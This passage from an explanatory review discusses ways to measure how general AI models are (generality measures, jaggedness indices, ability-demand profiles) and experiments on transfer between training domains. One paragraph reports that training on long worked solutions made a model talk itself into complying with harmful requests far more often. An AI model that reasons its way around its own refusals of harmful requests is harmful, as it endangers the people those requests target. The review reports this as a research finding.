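The place of the general factor of AI models in the typology therefore depends on what varies when a model is retested. Across separate runs of a fixed model, the factor is locally irrelevant. Across prompts or budgets, it could be locally homogeneous or locally heterogeneous, and a study modelled on COGITO could show which. Researchers could give thirty models the same nine benchmarks under the same hundred combinations of prompt and budget, compute a correlation matrix for each model, and compare these matrices with the one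 across models. They would have one advantage over Schmiedek and colleagues, because a fixed model that starts each session afresh doesn't improve with practice.

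## Measuring how general a single model is

A company choosing one model for one job would like a measure that needs only that model's row of the score matrix. The obvious candidate, how much the model's scores vary from task to task, can mislead. In 2021, the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave an example in which two agents take six tasks, each with four pass-or-fail questions, and both average 62.5%. The first agent's scores vary little between tasks (a variance of 0.016), while the second's vary a lot (0.203) and include two zeros.

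An agent's performance can vary between tasks because it has gaps in what it can do, or just because some tasks are harder than others. The first agent looks more general only if difficulty is ignored. The second agent is consistently good at the easy questions and fails the hard ones, while the first gets questions wrong at every level of difficulty, partly because it fails every question in one of the four subject areas.

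### Success as a function of difficulty

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore start by giving every question a difficulty. They plot the share of questions that an agent gets right at each level, which produces a curve, and they define capability as the area under it. They also calculate the mean difficulty of the agent's successes, counting each level of difficulty equally however many questions it contains. The spread is then

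spread = √(capability × (2 × mean difficulty of successes − capability))

and generality is 1 divided by the spread.

The formula compares the agent with an ideal one that solves every task up to a difficulty limit and none beyond it. The ideal agent's successes are spread evenly between zero and the limit, so their mean difficulty is half its capability. This makes both the bracket and the spread zero. Swapping an easy success for a hard one raises the mean difficulty and so increases the spread.

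Here are three invented systems, tested on difficulties from 0 to 10:

| What the system solves | Capability | Mean difficulty of successes | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half the questions at every level | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Only the harder half | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

For the last system, the bracket is 15 − 5 = 10, and the square root of 5 × 10 is 7.1. On a test with equally many questions at every level, all three systems would score 50%. The researchers also use a normalised version of generality that runs from −1 to 1, on which these systems score 1, 0 and −1.

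A system is highly general in this sense if it has few gaps below its own limit. A system that solved every trivial question and nothing else would be infinitely general, so assessing breadth requires looking at capability too. The measure also can't distinguish a system that knows half the subjects perfectly from one that is erratic at all of them, since both could solve half the questions at every level.

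Dhar and colleagues want AI researchers to evaluate generality instead of intelligence. They distinguish three assumptions behind tests of intelligence: that a system should handle many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that intelligence is a real inner property that causes a system's successes. They keep only the first, which lets a tester measure what a model can do without deciding whether something inside the model causes a general factor.

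Their formula is less convincing than their argument. They say they follow the 2021 measure, but they calculate the spread from how far the successes lie from their mean difficulty. This gives 3.2 both for the system that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and for the one that solves only the harder half, because each system's successes fill a block five units wide. A system that solved everything up to 10 would have a spread of 9.1 and so count as less general than one that stopped at 5. The 2021 formula gives both of these systems a spread of zero, since neither has gaps.

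### Mazes and letter series

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried their measure on 496 people solving Elithorn's mazes, a test in which the solver looks for the route through a lattice that collects the most dots. The 23 mazes varied in difficulty. The average normalised generality was 0.31. About 13% of the participants scored below zero because they failed more on the easy mazes. The researchers suggest that some of these people used strategies that suit only certain mazes, such as staying near the middle.

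No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance in the maze results, so the group had no dominant general factor. But some individuals were very general, solving nearly everything up to their limit. This is a real example of the pattern in the invented table, where models are broad and even but there is no general factor, though it is weaker than it looks. The 12.3% comes from single pass-or-fail items, which luck affects a lot, so it isn't comparable with the shares reported for whole benchmarks. Luck will also have made some people look more or less general than they are. And the measure only covers gaps within one kind of puzzle, so even a perfectly general maze solver might be very bad at arithmetic.

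In another study, 48 people and 12 computer programs worked on 35 letter series, either predicting the next letter or filling in a missing one. The researchers calculated the difficulty of each series from the length and running time of the programs that could generate it, without using any data from people. This measure still matched human performance fairly well, with an average normalised generality of 0.45.

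Two of the programs looked for arithmetic progressions, in which each letter is a fixed number of places after the last. They had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series of this kind but missed simple series that followed other patterns. Most programs that always gave the same letter had low generality. The exception always answered "a", which happened to be the solution to a few easy problems. The test had only 35 questions, so a few lucky answers can make a useless program look fairly general.

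The researchers also looked for diminishing returns, Spearman's idea that the general factor is weaker in abler groups. For individuals, this would mean that more capable people are less general. They found no sign of this. The correlation between capability and normalised generality was 0.03 for the mazes and 0.36 for the people who did the letter series. This doesn't settle whether correlations between tests weaken in abler groups, because an individual's gaps are a different quantity from those correlations.

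### Where the difficulty comes from

A system's measured generality depends on the difficulty scale as well as on its answers. One of the experiments used data from ten rats that had to tell a new odour from one they had smelled before. The difficulty of a trial was the number of odours to remember, which went up to about 70. For most of the rats, success hardly fell as the number grew, so their normalised generality was close to zero. This is more likely to mean that the number of odours is a poor guide to how hard a trial is for a rat than that the rats were specialists.

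Changing the difficulty scale can also change which system is the most general. In a further experiment, 419 computer classifiers sorted 150 iris flowers into three species. The researchers first rated a flower as difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. A type of decision tree was the most general classifier on that scale. They then rated the same flowers by how many conditions a decision tree needed to classify them, and a different kind of classifier, a support vector machine, was the most general. Both scales were reasonable choices.

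If nobody has an independent scale, researchers can take difficulty from the results themselves and count a question as hard if most agents fail it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues claim that a perfect positive manifold would necessarily mean that all agents are perfectly general. This is true only under that kind of scale, as an invented example with two systems shows:

| Question | Difficulty for people | System P | System Q |
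|---|---|---|---|
| Count the cups in a photo | 1 | Fail | Fail |
| Add two numbers | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| Solve an equation | 3 | Pass | Fail |
| Find an integral | 4 | Pass | Fail |

Only the equation and the integral separate the two systems, and the results on them correlate perfectly. If difficulty is the share of systems that fail, the addition has a difficulty of 0%, the equation and the integral 50%, and the cups 100%. Each system then passes every question up to some difficulty and none beyond it, so both are perfectly general. On the human scale, P fails only the easiest question, which is the least general pattern possible. Both systems are weak at counting cups, so on the first scale that weakness counts as difficulty of the question. Shared task effects disappear in the same way when an analyst standardises the columns.

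Even when difficulty is taken from the population, the claim holds only if each result is a pass or a fail. The invented models with scores such as 90, 70, 8 and 4 had perfect correlations between tasks, but their success fell gradually as the tasks got harder, so some spread remained.

Conversely, the researchers correctly point out that perfectly general agents produce high but imperfect correlations. They also warn that adding many copies of an AI system that is good only at a small set of hard problems can make the other agents look anomalous. If difficulty were measured independently, adding the copies would not change the other agents' results.

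### Distance from human performance

Morris and colleagues turn a model's distances from the human average, measured in standard deviations, into a single jaggedness index. To stop one extreme result from dominating, they first cut off these human-referenced scores at a limit, such as 3 in either direction. The index is the standard deviation of what remains:

J = √(average of (z − mean z)²)

where z is the model's human-referenced score on a task. With two tasks, J is just half the gap between the scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, half the distance from −1.02 on the visual puzzles to 1.99 in maths is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro, at 2.29 and 0.47, has an index of 0.91. It improved on both tasks but much more on the puzzles, so its average rose from 0.49 to 1.38 while its profile became smoother. Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, and two tasks are far too few to describe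 either model's range.

The result also depends on who the models are compared with, which in maths was experts. If a comparison with ordinary adults raised both models' maths scores to the limit of 3, the indices would be about 2.0 and 1.3 instead of 1.50 and 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro would still be less jagged than its predecessor, but its index would be almost as high as its predecessor's is now.

Test ceilings can also distort the index. The people in the comparison averaged 6.24 out of 15 on the maths test, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and 64.2% on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. A model that answered everything correctly would be 2.50 standard deviations above their average in maths but only 1.57 above it on the puzzles, giving it an index of 0.47. The cut-off can cause the opposite error, because a model three standard deviations above the human average in law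 and ten above it in chess would have an index of zero.

This method works worst on tasks that every adult can do. If everyone in the human sample gets full marks, the standard deviation is zero and the human-referenced score is undefined. A translation test given to chess engines has the same problem, because the engines' scores don't vary either. Tasks that are trivial for people are a large part of why AI models seem jagged, so a tester would need another way to include them, such as a pass mark.

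*ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures unevenness without human scores. It tests 304 models on Chinese-language tasks covering 22 dimensions, in areas such as medicine, law and reasoning. A model's "capability inconsistency" is the standard deviation of its scores across dimensions, divided by the sum of its average score and 0.1. Because of the division, equal gaps count for more in weaker models, whereas the jaggedness index would treat them alike. For example, a model with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 has an inconsistency of 0.11, while one with 0.4 and 0.2 has 0.25.

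Before this calculation, Fang and colleagues adjust the scores for each dimension's difficulty, which they estimate from the average performance of ten leading models. A weakness that all ten share therefore counts mostly as difficulty, as it does in the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the measure can still identify a model with unusual strengths.

*ReLE* also reports an "anisotropy index", which is 1 minus the average correlation between dimensions across all the models. Despite its name, the index doesn't measure how lopsided a single model is. The reported value of 0.74 implies an average correlation of only 0.26, a much weaker positive manifold than most studies find.

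### Matching abilities to demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called ADeLe, which rates questions by what they require. It has 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and understanding other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high demand). OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, following written descriptions of every level. Its ratings agreed well with ratings by five of the researchers on a sample of the questions.

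To profile a model, Zhou and colleagues take one demand scale at a time and keep only the questions that are rated no higher on any other scale. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 for natural science knowledge.

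This number is much less sensitive to the mix of questions than an ordinary score is. Llama answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each level-5 question to the test would lower Llama's accuracy to below 40%, but it would not change Llama's success rate at each level or its ability of 4.3.

A profile can also explain a failure. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2, though it is strong enough on the others. In the 15 models Zhou and colleagues tested, knowledge depended mostly on size, while training a model to reason at length was associated with better logical and mathematical reasoning and, more surprisingly, better social understanding. According to Cambridge Judge Business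 School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the method also helps explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason, since their tests demand different levels of the same abilities.

Zhou and colleagues call their profiles "non-populational" because the calculation uses only one model's results. But they still rely on the human population to make the scales comparable. As a rule of thumb, almost anyone can answer a level-1 question, and each further level divides the number of people who can answer by ten. About one person in a thousand should be able to answer a level-4 question, whether it is about law or logic.

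Comparing a model's abilities across scales therefore relies on the factor of ten being right for each scale. A model at level 4 in knowledge and level 3 in reasoning looks uneven, because one person in a thousand reaches its level of knowledge and one in a hundred reaches its level of reasoning. But if each step on the reasoning scale really divided the number of people by 30, only one person in 900 would reach level 3, and the same model, giving the same answers, would have two abilities that are about equally rare.

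Romero and Martínez-Plumed (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to replace the rule of thumb with estimates based on human test results, including international school assessments and data from the UK Biobank health study. Test takers are not a random sample of humanity, so the researchers use language models to extrapolate from one demographic group to another. This is an attractive way to fill gaps in the data, but it assumes that the models have accurate information about groups that the tests did not reach.

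### Ability categories from human psychology

Someone still has to choose which abilities go into a profile. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of artificial general intelligence that takes its list of abilities from psychology. A system qualifies if it matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, mathematical ability, long-term memory and visual processing. Each ability contributes a tenth of the total score.

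The categories come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from factor analyses of differences between people. Using them to assess one system need not commit the fallacy of division, because a profile requires only a sensible list of things to test. A tester can check a model's memory and reasoning without assuming that either is a single mechanism, or that the two are related in a model as they are across people.

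One reason to use this list is that researchers developed it long before language models existed, so its categories weren't chosen to suit AI developers' products. Morris and colleagues point out that such schemes have about ten to twenty main categories, enough to reveal strengths and weaknesses but few enough to take in quickly. The list can also expose weaknesses that exam-style benchmarks miss. For example, the theory includes memory because people differ in how well they form lasting memories. A model that starts every session afresh can't form any, however well it scores on law and physics exams.

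The main objection is that factor analysis can find only abilities in which people differ. Nearly everyone has two legs, so a factor analysis of human bodies would probably not produce a factor for having legs, although a robot without them would be at a serious disadvantage. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in hiring. Employers look for the skills that distinguish one applicant from another because they can assume that all adults share a foundation of perception, reasoning and communication, but they can't safely assume that an AI system has this foundation.

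This argument applies to any list derived from differences between adults, though Prunty and colleagues did not direct it at Hendrycks. Their own list includes object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. It was the weakest ability on average across the six Google and OpenAI models they profiled. The evidence is tentative because most of the test material was text and the estimate for object permanence was hard to separate from the estimates for other abilities. Still, it suggests where a list based on human differences might have a gap.

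Human categories may also group tasks badly for a model. If people who are good at algebra tend to be good at counting objects, psychologists may reasonably put both under mathematics. But a model could be excellent at one and poor at the other, and an average for the category would hide this. The total score hides even more. A model with full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory would score 90%, yet it might be useless for a job that takes several weeks to learn.

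Morris and colleagues add that human categories could lead testers to overlook abilities that people don't have, and that nobody has shown how well scores in these categories predict AI performance on practical work. Still, testers could address most of these problems by running more tests and publishing the whole profile. The ten abilities are a reasonable minimum for a broad assessment, as long as testers add tasks that every adult can do.

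### What one model's results leave open

Prunty and colleagues also examined how much of a profile can be worked out from one agent's answers. Two language models rated the demands of each of the 19,535 questions in their test. Some demands nearly always occurred together, so the researchers merged them, leaving eight abilities. Their statistical model estimates the chance of success by subtracting each demand from the matching ability, combining the results, and adding a constant that sets how easy success is overall.

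The method was tested on 20 simulated agents with known abilities, to see whether it could recover those abilities from the agents' answers alone. When each agent had its own constant, the method recovered strengths and weaknesses relative to the agent's own average well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values. It recovered the agents' overall levels poorly, with a correlation of 0.12.

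More questions of the same kind would not have fixed this. Adding 2 to every ability of an agent and subtracting 2 from its constant leaves the predicted chance of success on every question unchanged, so no set of answers can show which version is right. When Prunty and colleagues made all 20 agents share one constant, the correlation for overall level rose to 0.98. But each agent's level then depended on which others were in the group, so the researchers warn against comparing levels from groups analysed separately.

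Another solution is to set the constant by convention. ADeLe in effect does this by defining a model's ability as the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. That level doesn't depend on other models, but it is only as meaningful as the demand scale, which Zhou and colleagues tied to human performance.

Measuring the shape of a profile also requires an assumption. Prunty and colleagues assume that each step up in demand reduces an agent's margin over a question by the same amount for every ability, because they say that one agent's answers are not enough to distinguish a steeper scale from a greater ability. Suppose every question had a language demand of 2. An ability of 4 on a scale where each step subtracts 1 point would leave a margin of 2 points, and so would an ability of 6 on a scale where each step subtracts 2. The real test is close to this case, since 97% of its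 questions have a language demand of 1 or 2. Questions at more levels would help show how quickly success falls as demand rises.

The researchers used the same equations to create the simulated answers and to analyse them, so the 0.92 for shape does not test the assumption. They also don't claim that a level-4 demand on memory is as hard in absolute terms as a level-4 demand on social understanding. So their finding that real models are strong at recalling facts and weak at object permanence depends on how the rating scales line up.

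When testers profile a model, they can therefore do without data from other AI models more easily than without data from people. The letter series needed neither, because the researchers could calculate how hard each one was. Nobody has a similar formula for drafting a contract or calming an angry customer. To say that a model is equally good at both, a tester has to decide which contract-drafting tasks are as hard as which customer-service tasks, and the most practical way is still to find out how many people can do each.

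## Training experiments and transfer within one model

Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, where one ability underlies many tasks, from a "contingent" world, where developers improve many separate abilities together. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. To tell the two apart, researchers can train one model on a single task and measure how its scores on other tasks change.

Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world. Its component analysis suggests that Anthropic's work on office tasks and computer use did little for Claude's advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be odd if training on anything improved everything, though Epoch AI accepts that they might do it even if transfer were excellent. According to Krakauer, scores could also rise together because language models learn from overlapping collections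 of internet text and because AI labs tune their models to well-known benchmarks.

### A general factor without a general ability

Psychologists have worked out at least two ways a general factor could appear even if no single general ability exists. One is Thomson's sampling theory. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, independent processes, and each test uses 500 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests then share about 250. If a test score is the sum of the strengths of the processes it uses, and all the processes vary equally between people, the correlation between two tests is about 250/500, or 0.5.

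Tests may also use different shares of the processes. If one test uses a share p and another a share q, their correlation is √(pq). A single general factor with loadings of √p and √q would give the same correlation, so factor analysis can't distinguish one general ability from many processes.

The other is the mutualism model, which the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. In this model, abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. For example, a larger vocabulary might help people learn to reason, and better reasoning might help them work out what new words mean. Suppose people's aptitudes for vocabulary and reasoning are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and each adult ability equals its own aptitude plus 0.3 times the other adult ability. The correlation between the two abilities will be 2 × 0.3/(1 + 0.3²), or about 0.55.

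Sampling theory and mutualism both predict some transfer. In the sampling example, training that strengthens all 500 processes behind one test also strengthens half of those behind another, so the second test improves half as much. In the mutualism example, raising someone's aptitude for vocabulary by 1 point raises their vocabulary by 1.10 points and their reasoning by 0.33 points. Strong transfer in a model would therefore count against the contingent world, but it wouldn't prove that the model has one general ability.

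### The transfer ratio

To measure transfer from task A to task B, a researcher can start with three identical copies of a model, train one on A and another on B, and leave the third unchanged as a control. The researcher then tests all three on B.

transfer ratio = (B score after training on A − control's B score) / (B score after training on B − control's B score)

Suppose the control scores 40% on a law test, the copy trained on maths scores 46%, and the copy trained on law scores 60%. The ratio is 6/20, or 0.3, so maths training produced 30% of the improvement that law training did. A ratio of 0 means no transfer, and a negative ratio means training on A made the model worse at B. The ratio would be 0 in a purely contingent world, and 1 in a purely deep world if both kinds of training raised the one ability by the same amount.

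The copies start out identical, so differences in model size or age can't explain the result the way they can on a leaderboard. But an untrained control may not be enough. Most benchmarks use a marking program that looks for the answer in a particular place, and almost any training on questions and answers might teach a model to put it there. Suppose a fourth copy, trained only to follow the answer format, scores 44% on the law test. Relative to that baseline, maths training added 2 points and law training added 16, so the ratio is only 0.125.

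### Training on one domain at a time

Most of the recent experiments use one of two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked answers, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, and a program rewards the correct ones.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on mathematics, programming or logic puzzles. They tested each copy in all three domains. The untrained model averaged 22.5% in maths, 67.5% in programming and 9.1% on puzzles. Training changed these averages by the following numbers of points:

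| Trained on | Maths | Programming | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.0 | −3.2 | +13.4 |
| Programming | −3.3 | +6.5 | +13.5 |
| Puzzles | +7.0 | +3.9 | +52.9 |

Dividing each figure by the gain from direct training gives a transfer ratio of 0.25 from maths to puzzles and 0.28 from puzzles to maths. The ratio is −0.13 from programming to maths, −0.50 from maths to programming, and 0.60 from puzzles to programming. Direct training improved programming by only 6.5 points, so a change of a point or two would considerably alter the two ratios for transfer to programming.

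Training on programming raised the model's score on one puzzle test and lowered it on the other, so the transfer ratio of 0.25 from programming to puzzles combines two very different results. In the first test, Zebra, the model has to work out facts such as who lives in which house. The untrained model scored 0.3%, the copy trained on programming 31.2%, and the copy trained on puzzles 34.7%. In the second test, the model has to work out which characters are lying. Programming training lowered the score from 17.9% to 13.9%, while puzzle training raised it to 89.3%.

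The Zebra gain probably has little to do with logic. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions, and it scored 31.5% on Zebra before the new training. Programming training raised this to 32.1% and puzzle training to 36.6%. The transfer ratio from programming to Zebra is 0.90 for the first version and about 0.13 for the second. The prompt template also affects the score. One copy trained on puzzles scored 30.7% on Zebra with the template from its training and 0.6% with another.

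Transfer from maths to the puzzles about liars is more convincing because it appeared in both versions. Scores rose from 17.9% to 26.4% in the first and from 10.1% to 26.9% in the second, though training directly on the puzzles raised both above 80%.

Training only on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, cut the first version's programming average from 67.5% to 29.6%. The effects of training on different domains weren't additive. Maths training lowered the model's programming score by 3 points and puzzle training raised it by 4, but training on both lowered it by 23.

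Other experiments also found both gains and losses. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training on one domain improved performance on another in nine of the twelve pairings tested. Maths was the most useful domain to train on and the hardest to improve by training on other domains. In the worst case, training on SQL, a database query language, lowered maths performance by 4.0 points.

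Transfer can be large when the tasks are similar. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes training a small model in six social settings. Training on haggling over Craigslist adverts raised its score in another price negotiation from 0.174 to 0.491. Training on scheduling meetings lowered its scores in the other five settings by an average of 0.060, with the largest losses in haggling and job interviews. Learning something about negotiating prices would explain the gain in the second price negotiation, even if the model had not become more capable in general.

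### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The training method also matters. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger and newer Qwen model, on the same maths problems. They trained one copy to imitate a stronger model's solutions and the other with reinforcement learning.

| Test | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
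|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The two copies ended up about equally good at competition maths, but only one of them also improved at programming. Similar improvements in maths can therefore come with different changes in other abilities, which wouldn't happen if improvements in maths always came from a change in the same underlying capacity.

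These results don't give transfer ratios because Huan and colleagues didn't train any copies on the other tasks. Instead, they calculated a "transferability index", which divides the average percentage gain on other tasks by the average percentage gain in maths. The index can be misleading when the gain in maths is small. A third copy, fine-tuned on shorter solutions, improved much less at maths than the other two and got worse at programming. Its index for other reasoning tasks was 741.5, compared with 79.6 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning, mostly because the third copy's score on a planning test rose from 10.7% to 69.3%.

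Huan and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning generalises well and that fine-tuning often makes models forget other skills. Later work suggests that their fine-tuning was too short. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same base model on 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, they too found limited gains on some tests outside maths and losses on others. After eight passes, the model had improved at science and following instructions, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%.

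They also trained a copy on programming problems, which gives transfer ratios in both directions. That copy scored 66.9% on LiveCodeBench, so the ratio from maths to programming is 17.6/29.4, or 0.60. On AIME 2024, the untrained model scored 14.7%, the copy trained on programming 60.3%, and the copy trained on maths 66.0%, so the ratio from programming to maths is 45.6/51.3, or 0.89. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two sets of worked solutions came from different stronger models. Still, both ratios are far higher than those from Li and colleagues' experiment.

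The model seems to have transferred a way of working rather than knowledge of maths or programming. The long solutions included false starts, checks and changes of approach. When Ren and colleagues cut these and trained on only the tidy final solutions to the same maths problems, the AIME score rose only to 17.0% and the LiveCodeBench score to 40.3%. Training on long solutions to Countdown games, which involve little maths beyond arithmetic, raised the AIME score to 41.7%.

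The base model had not yet been trained to reason at length, so it had a lot to gain from learning to do so, and it could make that gain only once. A model that already checks its work in every subject might improve much less at maths from more training on programming. The ratio of 0.89 is therefore good evidence that a useful habit can spread between subjects, but a poor guide to what happens when a company adds more training to a finished reasoning model.

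The model also has to be capable enough to use the habit. With the same maths data and training schedule, an 8-billion-parameter version gained only 1.9 points on LiveCodeBench, and a 1.7-billion-parameter version showed little improvement or got worse on every test. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality did more harm, lowering the 14-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score from 37.5% to 20.4%.

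Training on the long solutions also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues used a program that searched for typical phrases and found signs that the model was talking itself into helping in 67.3% of its responses to such requests, up from 6.3% before training. After training on only the tidy solutions, the figure was 31.0%. They suggest the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own reasons to refuse.

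The amount of training data also explains part of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that comparisons often give the fine-tuned model one solution per problem, while the model trained with reinforcement learning learns from several attempts at each. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths by both methods. Reinforcement learning raised its average across 12 other reasoning tasks from 33.8% to 43.8%, and fine-tuning on about 15,000 solutions did less well. Fine-tuning on about 138,000 attempts, to match the number used in reinforcement learning, did as well or better. Most of those attempts had wrong final answers, but Hou and colleagues think they may still have contained useful steps.

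The general average rose by 10.0 points and the maths average by only 8.2, even though all the training was in maths. Three of the 12 tasks account for about 8 of the 10 points, so the average overstates the transfer. One of the three was MMLU-Pro, where the score rose from 9.2% to 45.7%. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a model could score about 10% by guessing. The untrained model did no better than that, and a copy fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions scored 1.1%, almost certainly because it failed to give answers that the marking program could read. On a test of choosing flights to fit a traveller's requirements, reinforcement learning in maths made no difference (34.8%, compared with 34.7% for the untrained model).

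The same problem can make transfer look worse than it is. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), reinforcement training raised one model's score on a maths benchmark from 46% to 80%, but its score for judging whether a table supports a statement fell from 64% to 7%, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

Tests avoid much of this difficulty if the untrained model already answers them in the right format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports one such case, in which a model learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 83% to 88% after reinforcement learning, averaged over four training runs, but didn't rise after fine-tuning alone. The gain is modest, and the transfer is only from one kind of maths to another.

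### What the model learned beforehand

Even the "untrained" control in these experiments has already been pretrained to predict an enormous amount of text, including a great deal of maths and code. Training a model on one domain might therefore bring out skills it already had in another.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 examples from one of six domains. Scores in maths, programming and science rose after training in other domains. Scores in logic, reading tables and predicting what code would do rose much less unless the model trained on those tasks directly. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the first three domains are common in pretraining text and the others are rare.

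They did not measure how often each domain appeared in that text, so this remains a hypothesis. Difficulty could explain some of the pattern, since easy maths and programming tests also gained more from training on other domains than hard ones did. For each training run, Cheng and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average across all tasks, which favours checkpoints that happen to do well outside the training domain.

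They took more care than most over answer formats. They used the same instructions in every run, trained until scores stopped rising, and checked that the larger model, which followed instructions better, showed the same pattern. But another control would be useful. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which rewarding random or even wrong answers improved Qwen models at maths. If almost any reinforcement learning has this effect, a gain in maths after training on programming may have nothing to do with programming. Researchers could check by training one copy of the model on the same programming problems with random rewards and using its score as the baseline for transfer. Most of these studies relied on Qwen, which is a drawback because the effect is much weaker in some other model families.

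The choice of training problems within a domain also affects transfer. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard maths and another mostly on hard maths. The second scored 2.8 to 6.3 points higher on all three maths tests but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test. A single figure for transfer from maths to programming would not show this difference.

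*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) looks for transfer during training by comparing the gradients for different domains. A gradient is the direction in which a training step changes the model's parameters. The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Nearly all the cosines were between −0.15 and 0.15. Maths and programming had negative cosines with almost every other domain, and their cosine with each other was the most negative of all.

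We would expect roughly near-zero cosines in the contingent world, but the paper treats their absolute size as uninformative and uses only their ranking across pairs. The conflict between maths and programming is consistent with the losses that Li and colleagues found but not with the large gains in Ren and colleagues' experiment, so the two subjects probably don't always conflict.

### Checkpoints from one training run

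Researchers can also correlate one model's scores on two tests across its training checkpoints. He, Chu and colleagues (2026) did this in *OmniVChat* for Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts sound and video. They trained it with reinforcement learning on artificially generated video conversations for 1,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 20 steps. One test set contained other artificial conversations, and another contained conversations that people recorded.

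Across the untrained model and its 50 checkpoints, scores on these two test sets correlated at 0.979, but the gains from one checkpoint to the next correlated at only 0.382. The two scores moved in the same direction in 28 of the 50 intervals, compared with about 25 expected by chance.

A shared upward trend can by itself produce a high correlation between two skills' scores across checkpoints. Suppose two unrelated skills each improve by 0.4 points per checkpoint because the training data covers both, and each test has independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Over 50 intervals, both scores rise by about 20 points, far more than the error, so they correlate at about 0.97. The gains between checkpoints correlate at zero, because the 0.4-point improvement is constant and only the independent errors vary.

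He and colleagues then averaged the scores in blocks of five checkpoints and compared the changes from one block to the next. The correlation rose to 0.911. Averaging reduces random error, so it can reveal real changes shared by the two scores. But two unrelated skills could also show a high correlation if both improved quickly at first and more slowly later, since their largest gains would fall in the same blocks. There were also only nine changes to correlate.

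He and colleagues take the agreement as support for transfer from artificial conversations to recorded ones, but say that the correlations don't identify how it happens. The training data and both test sets cover the same skills, such as recognising emotions and noticing that an object the user mentions isn't there, so the correlations don't show whether training on one ability improves a different one.

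To test whether maths training improves a model's programming, researchers should train it on maths alone and compare its programming scores with those of a control. Subtracting the trend, as the COGITO researchers did with practice, could hide the effect. If maths training steadily improved programming, that improvement would be part of the trend and would be subtracted with it.

Whether training in one subject appears to help or harm performance in others can depend on when researchers test the model. In Ren and colleagues' maths-only runs, scores on several tests outside maths, including LiveCodeBench, fell early in training, then recovered and ended higher than before training. A researcher who stopped during the dip would have reported negative transfer.

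## How strong factors and uneven profiles coexist

Several recent findings about AI models seem to conflict. Different tests rank the models in much the same order, yet each model is good at some things and poor at others. Two models tie on an index, yet one does much better work. Splitting a score into a model effect, a task effect and an interaction between them explains most of these cases, though the parts that matter differ from case to case.

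### Similar rankings, uneven profiles

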